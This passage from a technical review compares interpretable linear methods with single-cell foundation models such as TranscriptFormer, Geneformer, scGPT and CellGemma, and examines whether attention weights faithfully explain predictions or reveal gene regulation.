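and the vector UDwₖ holds one weight per gene. Suppose a gene has scaled loadings of 0.10 and −0.05 on two components and zero on the rest, and the classifier's weights for "T cell" on those two components are 2 and 1. The gene's weight is then 0.10 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.15. In a cell where the gene is two standard deviations above average, it adds 0.30 to the T-cell score. That multiplies the odds of "T cell" over a type for which the gene has no weight by e⁰·³, or about 1.35. No comparable formula exists for TranscriptFormer, where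 a gene's effect depends on the other genes in the cell.

The result is still a list of 22,000 weights for each cell type. Rudin often uses sparsity to measure the interpretability of models for structured data, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. By that standard, the pipeline is far from interpretable. Its accuracy barely changed across the numbers of genes and components that Souza and Mehta tried, but a list short enough for a doctor to check might not work as well.

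They measured accuracy with the macro F1 score. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give 0.72. The macro version averages F1 over cell types, which makes a rare type count as much as a common one.

In the February version of *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026), the pipeline had a mean macro F1 of 0.899, against 0.910 and 0.907 for two versions of TranscriptFormer. Souza and Mehta did not run TranscriptFormer themselves but took its scores from a public benchmark site, which covered only five tissues. Differences between their data splits and the site's could have accounted for such a small gap.

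In November they published a revision in which they ran the foundation models themselves, on identical splits of 26 tissues. The pipeline scored 0.887 and TF-Sapiens, the human version of TranscriptFormer, scored 0.911. This fairer comparison roughly doubled the gap. The gap also looks systematic, because TF-Sapiens did better on 294 of the 330 combinations of tissue and cell type, and its average lead across all combinations was 0.027. On this task the opaque model is more accurate, despite the paper's title. Fine-tuning, which the comparison left out, might increase its lead.

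The linear pipeline loses little accuracy for most purposes. It scored above 0.9 on more than half of the cell types. Most of its worst results were for T cells and natural killer cells, which are closely related immune cells, and TF-Sapiens also scored low on most of these. Neither method's scores are strong evidence of how it would perform on new patients, because Souza and Mehta split the data by cell, so the same donors could supply both training and test cells.

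The linear approach did better on less familiar data. Souza and Mehta labelled testis cells from one mammal using cells from another, across eight species. They used scTOP, which averages the profiles of each known cell type, ranks the genes within that average, corrects for the similarity between types, and assigns a new cell to the type it most resembles. scTOP scored 0.679, compared with 0.639 for Geneformer and 0.515 for TF-Sapiens.

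On the noisier human atlas, scTOP alone did worse than the foundation models. In heart tissue, it labelled some smooth muscle cells as red blood cells or monocytes, which are only distantly related to muscle. Souza and Mehta traced the mistake to a group of cells with a different level of technical noise, and they use this case to explain why the human pipeline needs the extra steps of gene selection and PCA. Their diagnosis resembles Rudin's story about the electrical grid.

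### Recognising infected cells

Distinguishing cells infected with SARS-CoV-2 from uninfected ones is closer to a medical question. An infected macrophage looks far more like a healthy macrophage than like an infected lung cell, so a single set of gene weights for all cells works poorly. Souza and Mehta sorted the cells into about 13 clusters by overall similarity, without using the infection labels, then trained a separate logistic regression in each cluster.

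In February this method scored 0.862, above every foundation model, but those models' scores again came from another group's paper, the one that introduced TranscriptFormer. In the November rerun it scored 0.850, which still beat most of the foundation models, and Souza and Mehta now describe the result as "competitive" with TF-Sapiens. The method loses little or no accuracy, but it is less simple because a reader needs 13 lists of gene weights instead of one and has to know which cluster the cell fell into. If a cell lies on the border between two clusters, a slight change in its profile could change the explanation and perhaps the label.

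The data came from only four donors, and the classifier was trained and tested within each donor. It had therefore learned from labelled infected cells of the same person it was tested on, whereas a diagnostic test would have to work without labelled cells from the patient.

### Embeddings used without further training

Researchers often don't yet know which cell types a sample contains, so they have no labels and must use a model's embeddings without fine-tuning. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) tested how well embeddings from scGPT and an early, six-layer Geneformer grouped cells of the same type in five data sets. Keeping only the 2,000 most variable genes worked better overall than either model, although scGPT did best on one set of blood cells.

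Batch effects were a particular weakness. On pancreas cells from five sources, Geneformer's embeddings grouped cells mainly by source and kept little information about cell type. Across the data sets, batch explained a larger share of the variation in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data, so the model had made batch effects worse. scGPT did better, and it beat one of the specialised correction methods on each of two data sets that varied by both donor and laboratory. However, scGPT's pretraining data had included both of those data sets.

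Kedzierska and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned their pretraining task. When scGPT had to predict hidden expression values without using its cell embedding, it predicted roughly the average value regardless of the true one. This suggests that the problem lay partly in pretraining, not only in how people used the embeddings afterwards.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. Chen and colleagues found that larger versions of Geneformer did better without fine-tuning, and that their embeddings grouped cells by type better than the original data did, even after standard batch correction. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* compared 13 foundation models with PCA. On a set of stomach cells, PCA scored 0.65 on a clustering measure where 1 is a perfect match, and only SCimilarity scored higher, at 0.68. But raw genes came last at grouping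 tumour cells in the cancer benchmark, so the models' advantage seems to vary with the tissue and with how a study processes the genes.

Not every method that beat the foundation models in these comparisons is transparent. scVI and Harmony both removed batch effects better, but scVI is itself a neural network, and Harmony repeatedly clusters the cells and shifts their PCA coordinates. Neither gives a doctor a readable rule. A laboratory that chose either one would gain accuracy and save computing time, but the reasons behind its results would be hardly easier to check.

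### Predicting what a perturbation does

Large models should have a clearer advantage in predicting how a cell will respond to a change that nobody has tried, because a table of existing cells does not contain the answer and knowledge from pretraining might help. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested this with five foundation models (including scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer) and two other deep-learning models. They also asked the models' developers to review their code.

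One experiment used cells in which researchers had switched up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline just added up the separate effects:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

The predicted log expression after changing genes A and B together is y_A + y_B − y₀, where y₀ is the value in untreated cells and y_A and y_B are the values after changing gene A or gene B alone. If a third gene's value is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after changing A and 7 after changing B, the prediction for changing both is 8. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

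Adding a pair's two separate effects cannot predict an interaction, where the joint effect differs from that sum. Interactions are rare, at about 4% of the 124,000 combinations of pair and measured gene. But the deep models did no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change. They seldom predicted synergy, where the joint effect exceeds the sum, and were usually wrong when they did.

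Another experiment tested predictions of the effect of silencing a gene that was absent from the training perturbations. The linear model approximates the table of results Y as GWPᵀ + b. Each row of G describes a measured gene in ten numbers, each row of P does the same for a silenced gene, W links the two, and b holds each measured gene's average over the training perturbations. No deep model consistently beat this formula, or even b alone. The linear model consistently performed best when P came from perturbation experiments in a different cell line. Embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation, which were trained on unperturbed cells, helped much less, so the kind of data mattered more than the complexity of the model for this task.

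A tie with the average, b, is weak evidence for transparent methods, though. The average is easy to understand, but it gives the same prediction for every silenced gene, so nobody could use it to choose a drug target. These results are stronger evidence that opaque models don't justify the resources they require than that transparent ones succeed.

### The dispute over metrics

Defenders of deep learning replied that the metrics were at fault. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tests 13 metrics on 14 data sets to see whether each clearly separates a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative, as a sound metric should. It finds that mean squared error often fails this test, as does a common correlation measured against untreated cells. Metrics that rank predictions or give more weight to the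 genes that respond pass more reliably. On those metrics, deep models beat the average and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline.

A model can predict every responding gene correctly and still have a higher total squared error than a baseline that predicts no specific effect. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and measurement noise adds an expected squared error of 0.09 to every gene. The baseline's total squared error is 1,000 × 0.09 + 20 × 1 = 110. A model that gets all 20 responding genes exactly right but is typically off by 0.15 on the other 980 has a total of 90 + 980 × 0.0225, or about 112.

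The reply does not overturn the earlier result, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had already repeated their comparison for pairs using only the genes that changed most, and the deep models still performed worse. *Diversity by Design* (2025) agrees that common metrics reward predicting the average, but warns that these metrics can also promote brittle models with uninformative predictions.

In the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition to predict perturbation effects, an entry's rank could depend heavily on the metric. In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, Lapierre describes entering a simple regression on averaged cells, which came 38th of more than 1,200 entries overall but first on correlation.

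The argument continued through 2026. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) argued in favour of foundation models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*; they work at GenBio AI, which develops such models. In November, *The Delta Gap* (2026) reported that a trivial linear baseline still beat every deep variant tested on a standard gene-silencing data set. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) found limited agreement about which type of model is best, partly because studies apply the same metrics to very different numbers of genes.

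### CellGemma

On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania released CellGemma, a model with a broader lead. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the Gemma language model on 564 million expression profiles and then on experiments covering 15,905 perturbations, including drugs, silenced genes and immune signals.

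CellGemma builds on the average response across the data set, a baseline that earlier models had failed to beat. It receives this average and a list of the genes most active in an untreated cell, then outputs a ranked list of genes whose expression should be above or below the average. A small second network turns the list into expression values. Because the average is supplied, the large model can be used to predict only how a particular cell differs from it, and a reader can separate the transparent average from the model's opaque correction.

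Repeated perturbation experiments never agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can score. Over 32 held-out settings, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, measured by how well predicted changes in expression correlated with real ones. The population average recovered 33%, and the best published rival able to handle a broad range of settings recovered 31%. The advantage varied a good deal, as these correlations show:

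| Held-out setting | CellGemma | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| New drug (Tahoe-100M data) | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| New cell line (Tahoe-100M data) | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| New silenced gene, K562 leukaemia cells | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| New silenced gene, RPE1 retinal cells | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Patients' tumours, within a study | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Patients' tumours, across studies | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The gain was smallest for silenced genes in RPE1 cells, the kind of task on which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had found no benefit from deep learning. It was large for new drugs and for patients' tumours, but the correlation for tumours nearly halved in a test on a different study, which is consistent with remaining batch effects.

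Wang and colleagues then tested some predictions in the laboratory. They wanted thyroid cancer cells to display more GPNMB, a surface protein that CAR T cells can target. They used CellGemma to simulate the effects of 15,000 compounds and of silencing every gene. Some of the compounds it picked, none of which had appeared in its training or evaluation data, raised GPNMB and helped CAR T cells kill the cancer cells. This result cannot be an artifact of a benchmark metric, but the experiment did not test whether a simpler model would have picked equally good compounds.

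### Where a trade-off exists

The accuracy argument now has real support in predicting how cells respond to unfamiliar drugs. A laboratory that used a published alternative to CellGemma for this task would lose accuracy. Rudin's rule would require more evidence, because none of the eight alternatives in the comparison was a linear regression. The obvious experiment is to give a linear model the same average response and drug data, and have it predict only the deviations from that average. If much of CellGemma's gain comes from its training data or from starting with the average, a transparent model might achieve some of the same gain.

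Transparent linear methods are slightly less accurate than large models at naming cell types, by about 0.02 in macro F1. They lose almost no accuracy at recognising infected cells, and the patient-level cancer results showed no consistent loss. Whether they are worse at predicting the effects of silencing single genes remains in dispute. So far, opaque models have therefore improved accuracy least on the tasks closest to a clinical test. The best case for using them is in drug discovery, where an experiment can check the prediction before it affects anyone.

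CellGemma's advantage may not extend to choosing a treatment. Park (2026) notes in *CellGemma*, a summary of the release for Korean developers, that the model is for research and not for diagnosis or treatment decisions, and that its training data lean heavily towards cancer cell lines and immune cells.

Even with better data, a patient could not tell from a higher average what to expect. Suppose a new model raises the correlation by 0.3 for six patients and lowers it by 0.2 for four. The average improves by 0.1, but it does not show which four patients get worse predictions. Correlation also does not measure whether the predicted changes are the right size, so a model that predicts every change at a tenth of its true strength can score perfectly, although the strength of a drug's effect may decide whether it works.

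A similar problem arises within each tumour. Palla points out in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that the usual metrics effectively measure only how well a model captures the average shift in expression. If a drug changes 95% of a tumour's cells and leaves 5% untouched, the average looks almost the same as if every cell had responded, even though the untouched cells could cause a relapse.

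The thyroid experiments include a small example of uneven benefit. In TPC-1, one of the three cell lines, the chosen compounds barely increased killing by CAR T cells. A patient whose tumour behaved like TPC-1 would have gained very little from them, even if the model scored well on average.

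## How attention weights are turned into lists of important genes

A laboratory that uses a large model because it predicts better than a transparent one needs another way to explain the model's predictions. Developers of single-cell transformers usually turn to the attention weights, which the model computes anyway and which refer to pairs of named genes. Wagle, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable deep learning in single-cell omics*, classify this kind of interpretability as "intrinsic" because it comes from the network's design. Raw attention matrices are far too large to read, so people condense them into a short list of genes, and how they do so affects which genes rank highest.

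### scBERT's ranking of genes

scBERT is one of the earliest transformers for single-cell data. Its developers pretrained it on 1.1 million cells and fine-tuned it to name cell types, as they describe in *scBERT as a large-scale pretrained deep language model for cell type annotation* (2022). It takes up to 16,906 genes at once, so the attention matrix of a single head would have about 286 million entries. To save memory, scBERT uses an approximation, Performer, that computes the output of attention without storing this matrix. The developers recovered the weights by replacing V with an identity matrix, so that the attention step outputs the weights themselves.

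The ranking starts from Aᵢⱼ, the share of attention that gene j receives when a layer updates gene i. scBERT's developers averaged these weights over all heads and layers to get Āᵢⱼ, then added up everything that each gene receives:

sⱼ = Σᵢ Āᵢⱼ

The weights for each updated gene add up to 1, so the mean score across genes is 1. A gene with a score of 5 receives five times the average attention.

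These scores describe one cell. To get a list for a whole cell type, the usual method is to add up the scores of its cells. *scTrans* (2025), which introduced a later transformer for naming cell types, gives the formula:

wⱼₖ = Σ aᵢⱼ, summed over all cells i in Cₖ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention on gene j in cell i, and Cₖ is the set of cells that the model labelled as type k. The genes with the highest totals form the list. scBERT's developers also compared each cell type with the others, because some genes receive a lot of attention everywhere. For example, a gene that scores 6 in every cell type does not help characterise alpha cells, but one that scores 3 in alpha cells and 0.5 elsewhere belongs on their list.

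The developers checked their lists on four types of hormone-producing cell from the human pancreas. The top genes included known markers, such as LOXL4 for alpha cells and ADCYAP1 for beta cells. Almost all the others differed in expression between the cell types according to DESeq, a standard statistical test. When the developers compared the top 50 genes for each type with PanglaoDB, a catalogue of marker genes, the best match was always the correct cell type.

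The ranking therefore picks out genes characteristic of a cell type. But DESeq, which doesn't use a transformer, also found nearly all of them, so it is unclear how much the attention weights added.

### Different ways to combine the same weights

*Harnessing the Power of Single-Cell Large Language Models with Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses attention weights from only the final layer. It averages them across heads, takes the weights from the cell's own token to each gene, and subtracts the result for one group of cells from the result for a closely related group.

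*Geneformer-guided multiomics integration identifies Pbx1 as a network hub* (2026), a study of ageing in blood stem cells, instead uses attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Before multiplying, it replaces each matrix A with ½(A + I), where I is the identity matrix. The identity term represents the part of a gene's vector that bypasses attention. The factor of ½ is an assumption, and it treats half of every vector as bypassing attention in every layer, whatever the real proportion in that cell.

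The choice of which layers to use can matter a good deal because attention patterns differ between layers. *Towards a Cytometry Foundation Model* (2026) describes a four-layer decoder for cytometry data, which are measurements of proteins on individual cells. In most layers, the attention weights on cells spanned several orders of magnitude, but in one layer they were much more uniform. Averaging over layers would mix the more uniform weights with the others, while using only the last layer would ignore them. Two laboratories using different methods could therefore get different lists of important genes from the same model and the same patient.

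### Pathways as tokens

Even a good list of genes needs interpretation, because biologists often think in terms of pathways, which are sets of genes that take part in the same process. *Transformer for one stop interpretable cell type annotation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced TOSICA, a transformer whose tokens are pathways. Users train TOSICA from scratch on labelled cells, so it is not a foundation model, but its design has influenced later work.

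Before training, the user chooses a database of pathways. The software turns it into a mask, M, which contains a 1 where a gene belongs to a pathway and a 0 where it does not. TOSICA multiplies its learned weights W by the mask, entry by entry, and applies the result to the cell's expression profile e:

W′ = W ∗ M
t = W′e

Suppose a pathway contains only the first and third of four genes, with learned weights of 0.5 and −0.2. If the four expression values are 4, 7, 5 and 2, the pathway's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. The other two genes cannot affect this value. By default, TOSICA repeats this calculation 48 times with different weights, so each pathway becomes a vector of 48 numbers. It then adds a class token, which collects information from the pathways through attention. TOSICA predicts the cell type from that token.

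TOSICA's attention is easier to read because the class token attends to at most 300 named pathways by default, instead of thousands of genes, and anyone can check which genes feed into each pathway. This design did not reduce accuracy. TOSICA averaged 86.7% over six data sets, the highest of 19 methods.

In one example, TOSICA labelled some mouse pancreas cells as proliferating although the reference data labelled them as mature. These cells had higher attention on a set of genes that a microRNA may regulate. One important gene in that set was *Sparc*, which earlier research had linked to the development of this cell type. The cells' expression profiles also resembled those of proliferating cells. These findings are good evidence for the new label, but they do not show that TOSICA chose it because of that gene set.

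Much of TOSICA remains hard to interpret. It scores a gene's importance to a pathway by averaging the absolute values of the gene's 48 weights. The score therefore does not show whether the weights are positive or negative, and it is the same in every cell, even one where the gene's count is zero. After the attention step, the information passes through two more dense layers, which the attention weights do not describe.

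The pathway names may also be misleading. Chen, Xu and colleagues tried random masks, which assign genes to tokens without regard to biology. Accuracy was usually similar, although training took longer and accuracy was lower on one data set. The mask controls which genes can contribute to a token, but it does not force the token to represent the pathway's activity. A token named "interferon signalling" might separate two cell types because of one gene that also belongs to several other pathways.

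Some of the biological findings also rest on weak statistics. In one type of immune cell from oesophageal tumours, attention on a growth-factor pathway rose with cancer stage, with a correlation of 0.29 and a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴. Such a small p-value for a modest correlation implies that the test treated cells as independent samples, although the whole data set had only 43 patients, spread over nine cancers.

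Tang, He and colleagues (2026) combined pathway tokens with a foundation model in *scProtoTransformer*. They trained their transformer to reproduce scGPT's cell embeddings, then fine-tuned it with labels. To test its interpretability, they looked for pathways that received unusually high attention in CD8+ T cells, which kill infected or cancerous cells. The genes in the top pathway were highly expressed in those cells.

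This result shows that the pathway is relevant to CD8+ T cells, but the model might have used something else to recognise them. Tang and colleagues also removed the pathway mask, which lowered scores on three cell-typing data sets by 0.02 to 0.05. The mask therefore helps the model somewhat, but removing it does not test the attention weights either. scProtoTransformer has six layers, and after the first, each pathway's token also contains information from other pathways.

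### What an attention weight leaves out

A small example shows why the gene with the most attention may not matter most. Suppose a cell has three genes and the model uses a single attention step to calculate a score for "T cell". Each gene's value vector would then push the score up or down by some amount if the gene received all the attention. Call this amount its value term. A gene's contribution to the score is its attention weight multiplied by its value term:

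| Gene | Attention weight | Value term | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 |

The total score is 0.37. Gene A receives 70% of the attention but makes the smallest contribution, while gene B provides most of the support for the label. Gene C counts against the label, which its attention weight cannot show because attention weights are never negative.

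If gene A were deleted and nothing else changed, softmax would divide gene A's attention between B and C, giving them weights of 0.67 and 0.33, and the score would rise to 1.00. Gene A was therefore holding the score down by taking attention away from B, so a list that ranked it as the top reason for the label would mislead a doctor.

Attention weights are also not specific to any one output. A model that chooses among 20 cell types calculates all 20 scores from the same attention weights, so the weights are the same whether the question is why a cell was labeled "T cell" or why it was not labeled "natural killer cell". Averaging the weights over all T cells does not solve this, because the average shows where attention falls in T cells, not what raises the T-cell score.

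Each attention weight also covers only one step of the calculation. It leaves out the feed-forward network and the part of a gene's vector that bypasses attention, although a gene can affect the output through either.

In later layers, a token's gene name no longer reliably indicates what information the token carries. For example, the first layer might copy information about the T-cell marker CD3D into the token for a housekeeping gene. If the fifth layer then gives that token a lot of attention, the housekeeping gene will rank high, although the useful information came from CD3D.

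### The dispute in language research

Language researchers had argued about these problems before scBERT appeared. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They mainly tested recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and then combine the results with one attention layer.

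"Attention is not Explanation" measured how much a prediction changed when each word was deleted in turn, then compared the ranking of words by this change with their ranking by attention. The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ was about 0.3. Attention also agreed only weakly with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word. Agreement with gradients was much better in simple networks that process each word separately, with τ rising from 0.37 to about 0.65 on the film reviews. This suggests that mixing information between words is part of the problem, and single-cell transformers mix information between genes in every layer.

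Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) used the same tests on hospital notes and also found only modest agreement between attention weights and gradients in recurrent networks. Although these are medical models, they read text rather than gene expression.

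Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights were artificial. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, and nobody had shown that a trained network would produce the alternatives. With a 179-word review, it is also easy to find some combination of weights that preserves a single output number. They added that attention might provide one of several possible explanations.

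Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several better tests. They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On a task that sorted news articles into world and business stories, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could not explain much. On a task that identified diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, which suggests that attention mattered more there. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for that group less surprising.

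In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights and 0.863 with equal weights. They also trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. These alternative weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, and they lowered the simpler network's score on film reviews to 0.700. On a task about anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

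So learned attention is not arbitrary, and it can identify words that are useful for a task. That may be enough for a biologist who wants candidate marker genes. But a word can be useful to a second network without having determined the first network's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also accepted the finding that attention agrees poorly with the effect of deleting words. This finding matters more for a patient's test result, because a doctor would want to know whether the result depended on a particular gene.

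Later work has not removed the doubts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could train networks with alternative attention for classification but not for question answering or inference. Naming cell types is a classification task, so the doubts still apply to it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that had been told not to use a certain word. In cases where the model was otherwise very likely to use it, average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not. These figures, like scBERT's ranking, are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that made the difference.

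### Why known marker genes are not enough

Most of the single-cell evidence above is agreement with known biology, which makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful. Marker genes differ strongly between cell types, so many ways of ranking genes will find them. For example, a classifier might recognise alpha cells by a batch effect because most of them came from one laboratory. Its attention could still be highest on alpha-cell markers, so the resulting gene list would look reassuring.

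The comparison can also be circular, since experts often use marker genes to label the training cells. Chen, Lu and Rao (2024), in *A self-training interpretable cell type annotation framework using specific marker gene*, go further and train a TOSICA-style classifier on provisional labels calculated from marker genes. If the classifier's attention then highlights pathways that contain those markers, the match is hardly independent confirmation.

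Attention weights can still help find faults in a model. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges great caution but notes that the weights may show that a model is focusing on the wrong part of the data. If a classifier gives a lot of attention to genes that respond to tissue handling, a laboratory has good reason to investigate, even before it knows whether those genes affect the output.

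A gene-level explanation that a doctor could rely on would need to specify the output it explains, such as "T cell rather than natural killer cell", and show whether each gene raised or lowered the score for that output in this patient's cells. Attribution methods aim to provide this, unlike the attention rankings above.

Researchers should also test the explanation by removing genes from the input. If it lists ten genes as the main reasons for a label, removing them should lower the label's score more than removing ten other genes with similar expression. The list should also do better than one from an ordinary differential expression test, or there is little point in using the model. Because related genes can substitute for one another, researchers should remove them in groups as well as individually.

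Two further checks would guard against lists that only look convincing. Researchers can retrain the model from several random starting points and see whether the same genes rank highest. They can also train it on shuffled labels. If the resulting list for alpha cells still contains alpha-cell markers, those markers come from patterns in the expression data, and finding them in the original list is not evidence that the original model used them to recognise alpha cells.

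## Testing whether attention shows gene regulation in Geneformer and scGPT

Each attention weight belongs to a pair of genes, so many researchers have gone further than ranking single genes and read the weights as a gene regulatory network, a map of which genes directly raise or lower the expression of which others. The usual reasoning, given by Baek and colleagues, is that each attention head may learn a particular kind of relationship between genes, so some heads may focus on regulation, and their weights would provide a draft of the network. A reliable network would be useful in medicine because it could suggest which gene is driving a disease and which one a drug should target, whereas a list of marker genes mostly helps to identify the cell.

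*Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether attention shows gene regulation in Geneformer and scGPT. It reports 37 analyses with 153 statistical tests. Attention recovered some known regulatory links, but it did not help predict which genes change when researchers silence another gene. The number of tests makes the evidence look broader than it is, because only 95 of them produced p-values and several of the analyses used ordinary correlations instead of attention. Of those 95 tests, 63 remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

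### A regulatory link and its effect

A transcription factor is a protein that raises or lowers the activity of genes, usually by attaching to DNA near them. TRRUST, a public database, lists about 8,400 links between transcription factors and their target genes, which its curators collected from published experiments. Kendiukhov first tested link recovery, which is whether gene pairs listed in TRRUST receive higher attention than other pairs.

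The other test was whether attention could predict the effects of CRISPR interference, a laboratory method for silencing a chosen gene. If attention reflects regulation, the genes that have high attention with the silenced gene should be the ones whose expression changes.

A method can succeed at link recovery and fail at effect prediction. If transcription factor A directly activates gene B, but another factor takes over when A is missing, silencing A hardly changes B despite the direct link. If A activates C, and C activates D, silencing A may change D a great deal although A has no direct link to D.

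Kendiukhov scored each gene pair by running untreated cells through Geneformer and averaging the attention weights in each layer over all heads and cells. The comparison method was Spearman correlation, which measures how consistently two genes rise and fall together and doesn't need a foundation model. The results below are AUROCs. For effect prediction, the AUROC is the chance that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

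Kendiukhov chose Geneformer's layer 13 (counting from 0) in advance because it had recovered TRRUST links best in a separate set of brain cells. Trying all 18 layers and reporting the best would have inflated the score.

### Predicting which genes change

The main data came from a large published experiment on K562 leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov could evaluate attention for 280 silenced genes. Geneformer's attention scored 0.704 and correlation scored 0.703, a difference well within chance (p = 0.73). Pretraining on millions of cells gave attention no advantage over a correlation computed from 2,000 cells.

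Much simpler measures did better than either. Ranking genes by how much their expression varies among untreated cells gave an AUROC of 0.881. Ranking them by average expression or by the share of cells in which the gene's count is zero also beat attention.

To test whether attention contains information that these simple gene statistics lack, Kendiukhov trained a logistic regression to predict which genes would change, first using only the three statistics and then adding attention. The data covered 559,720 pairs, each matching one of 280 silenced genes with one of 1,999 possible responders, and the possible responder changed in 2.8% of them. The regression scored 0.895 with the three statistics alone and 0.0004 lower with attention added.

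The same analysis of RPE1 retinal cells covered 1,167 silenced genes:

| Information used | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of each gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene statistics together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change after adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In the RPE1 results, attention clearly outperformed correlation but added nothing beyond the gene statistics. It probably did better than correlation because it more closely tracks which genes respond easily. A comparison with correlation alone could therefore have misled a researcher into reporting that Geneformer had learned regulation that correlation misses.

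Kendiukhov checked whether the result held under different test conditions. One check kept the genes being predicted in the test data out of the training data. Another replaced logistic regression with decision trees, which can detect more complicated patterns. Adding pair scores improved AUPRC by at most 0.009 in any version. In a further test, Kendiukhov matched each gene that changed with five unchanged genes that had similar expression statistics. Attention then scored 0.609 on its own, but adding it to the statistics still did not improve the predictions.

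The result for attention alone is less stable. Its score on K562 cells rose to 0.743 in layer 15, and a later analysis in Kendiukhov's supplement to the preprint found 0.787 in layer 14. When researchers had activated genes instead of silencing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation scored 0.65. However, variance scored higher than attention in every K562 silencing comparison, including the later analysis, where it reached 0.887. The conclusion that simple statistics do better is therefore more secure than any single score for attention.

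### Why variable genes are easier to detect as changed

A gene's variance predicts its response partly because of how RNA counts work, even though noisy measurements usually make a change harder to detect. Suppose silencing a gene halves the expression of two others, and the experiment measures 150 silenced cells. One gene normally has four RNA molecules per cell, so its total drops from about 600 to 300, which is easy to detect. The other normally has one molecule in every 200 cells, so its expected total drops from 0.75 to 0.375, a difference no statistical test could detect. This rare gene also has a very low variance, because nearly all its counts are zero.

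Kendiukhov calls this difference between genes "susceptibility". Biology may also contribute to it. A gene that varies a lot among untreated cells may respond to stress or to the stage of cell division, and silencing many different genes can affect both.

Variance predicts the response without any information about which gene the researchers silenced, so it gives the same ranking for all 280 experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' average baseline had the same weakness. The high score for variance shows that a method can do well on this task without capturing any gene regulation, so a score of 0.70 for attention is not evidence that attention has captured it.

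### Could the test have detected a real effect?

A result of zero is informative only if the test could have found an effect. Kendiukhov (2026) acknowledged in the February preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, that the study had no decisive check of this kind, but the published version adds one.

To test whether the analysis could find known regulatory links, Kendiukhov simulated 5,000 cells with 300 genes, including 20 transcription factors that each directly controlled six to eight targets. Adding pair scores to the gene statistics raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, depending on the strength of the direct and indirect effects. When Kendiukhov shuffled the list of true targets, the change was close to zero. The analysis can therefore detect information about pairs, so a fault in the code is unlikely to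 explain the result on real cells.

The simulation was an easy test, though, because Kendiukhov had rescaled every gene so that variance carried no information about which genes were targets. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.52 means the gene statistics alone did no better than guessing. In the K562 data they already scored 0.895, so the gain there could be at most 0.105. A harder simulation would include weak links among genes that also differ greatly in variance. Without one, the study rules out a large contribution from attention more convincingly than a small one.

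Kendiukhov also calculates that 559,720 pairs give a better than 99% chance of detecting a gain of 0.005. That is probably optimistic, because the pairs are not independent. They involve only 280 silenced genes and reuse the same candidate responders for each one.

### Switching off attention heads

Averaging over heads could hide a few that specialise in regulation. Kendiukhov therefore scored each of Geneformer's 324 heads on how well its attention recovered TRRUST links. The average score was 0.58, while the best five heads scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

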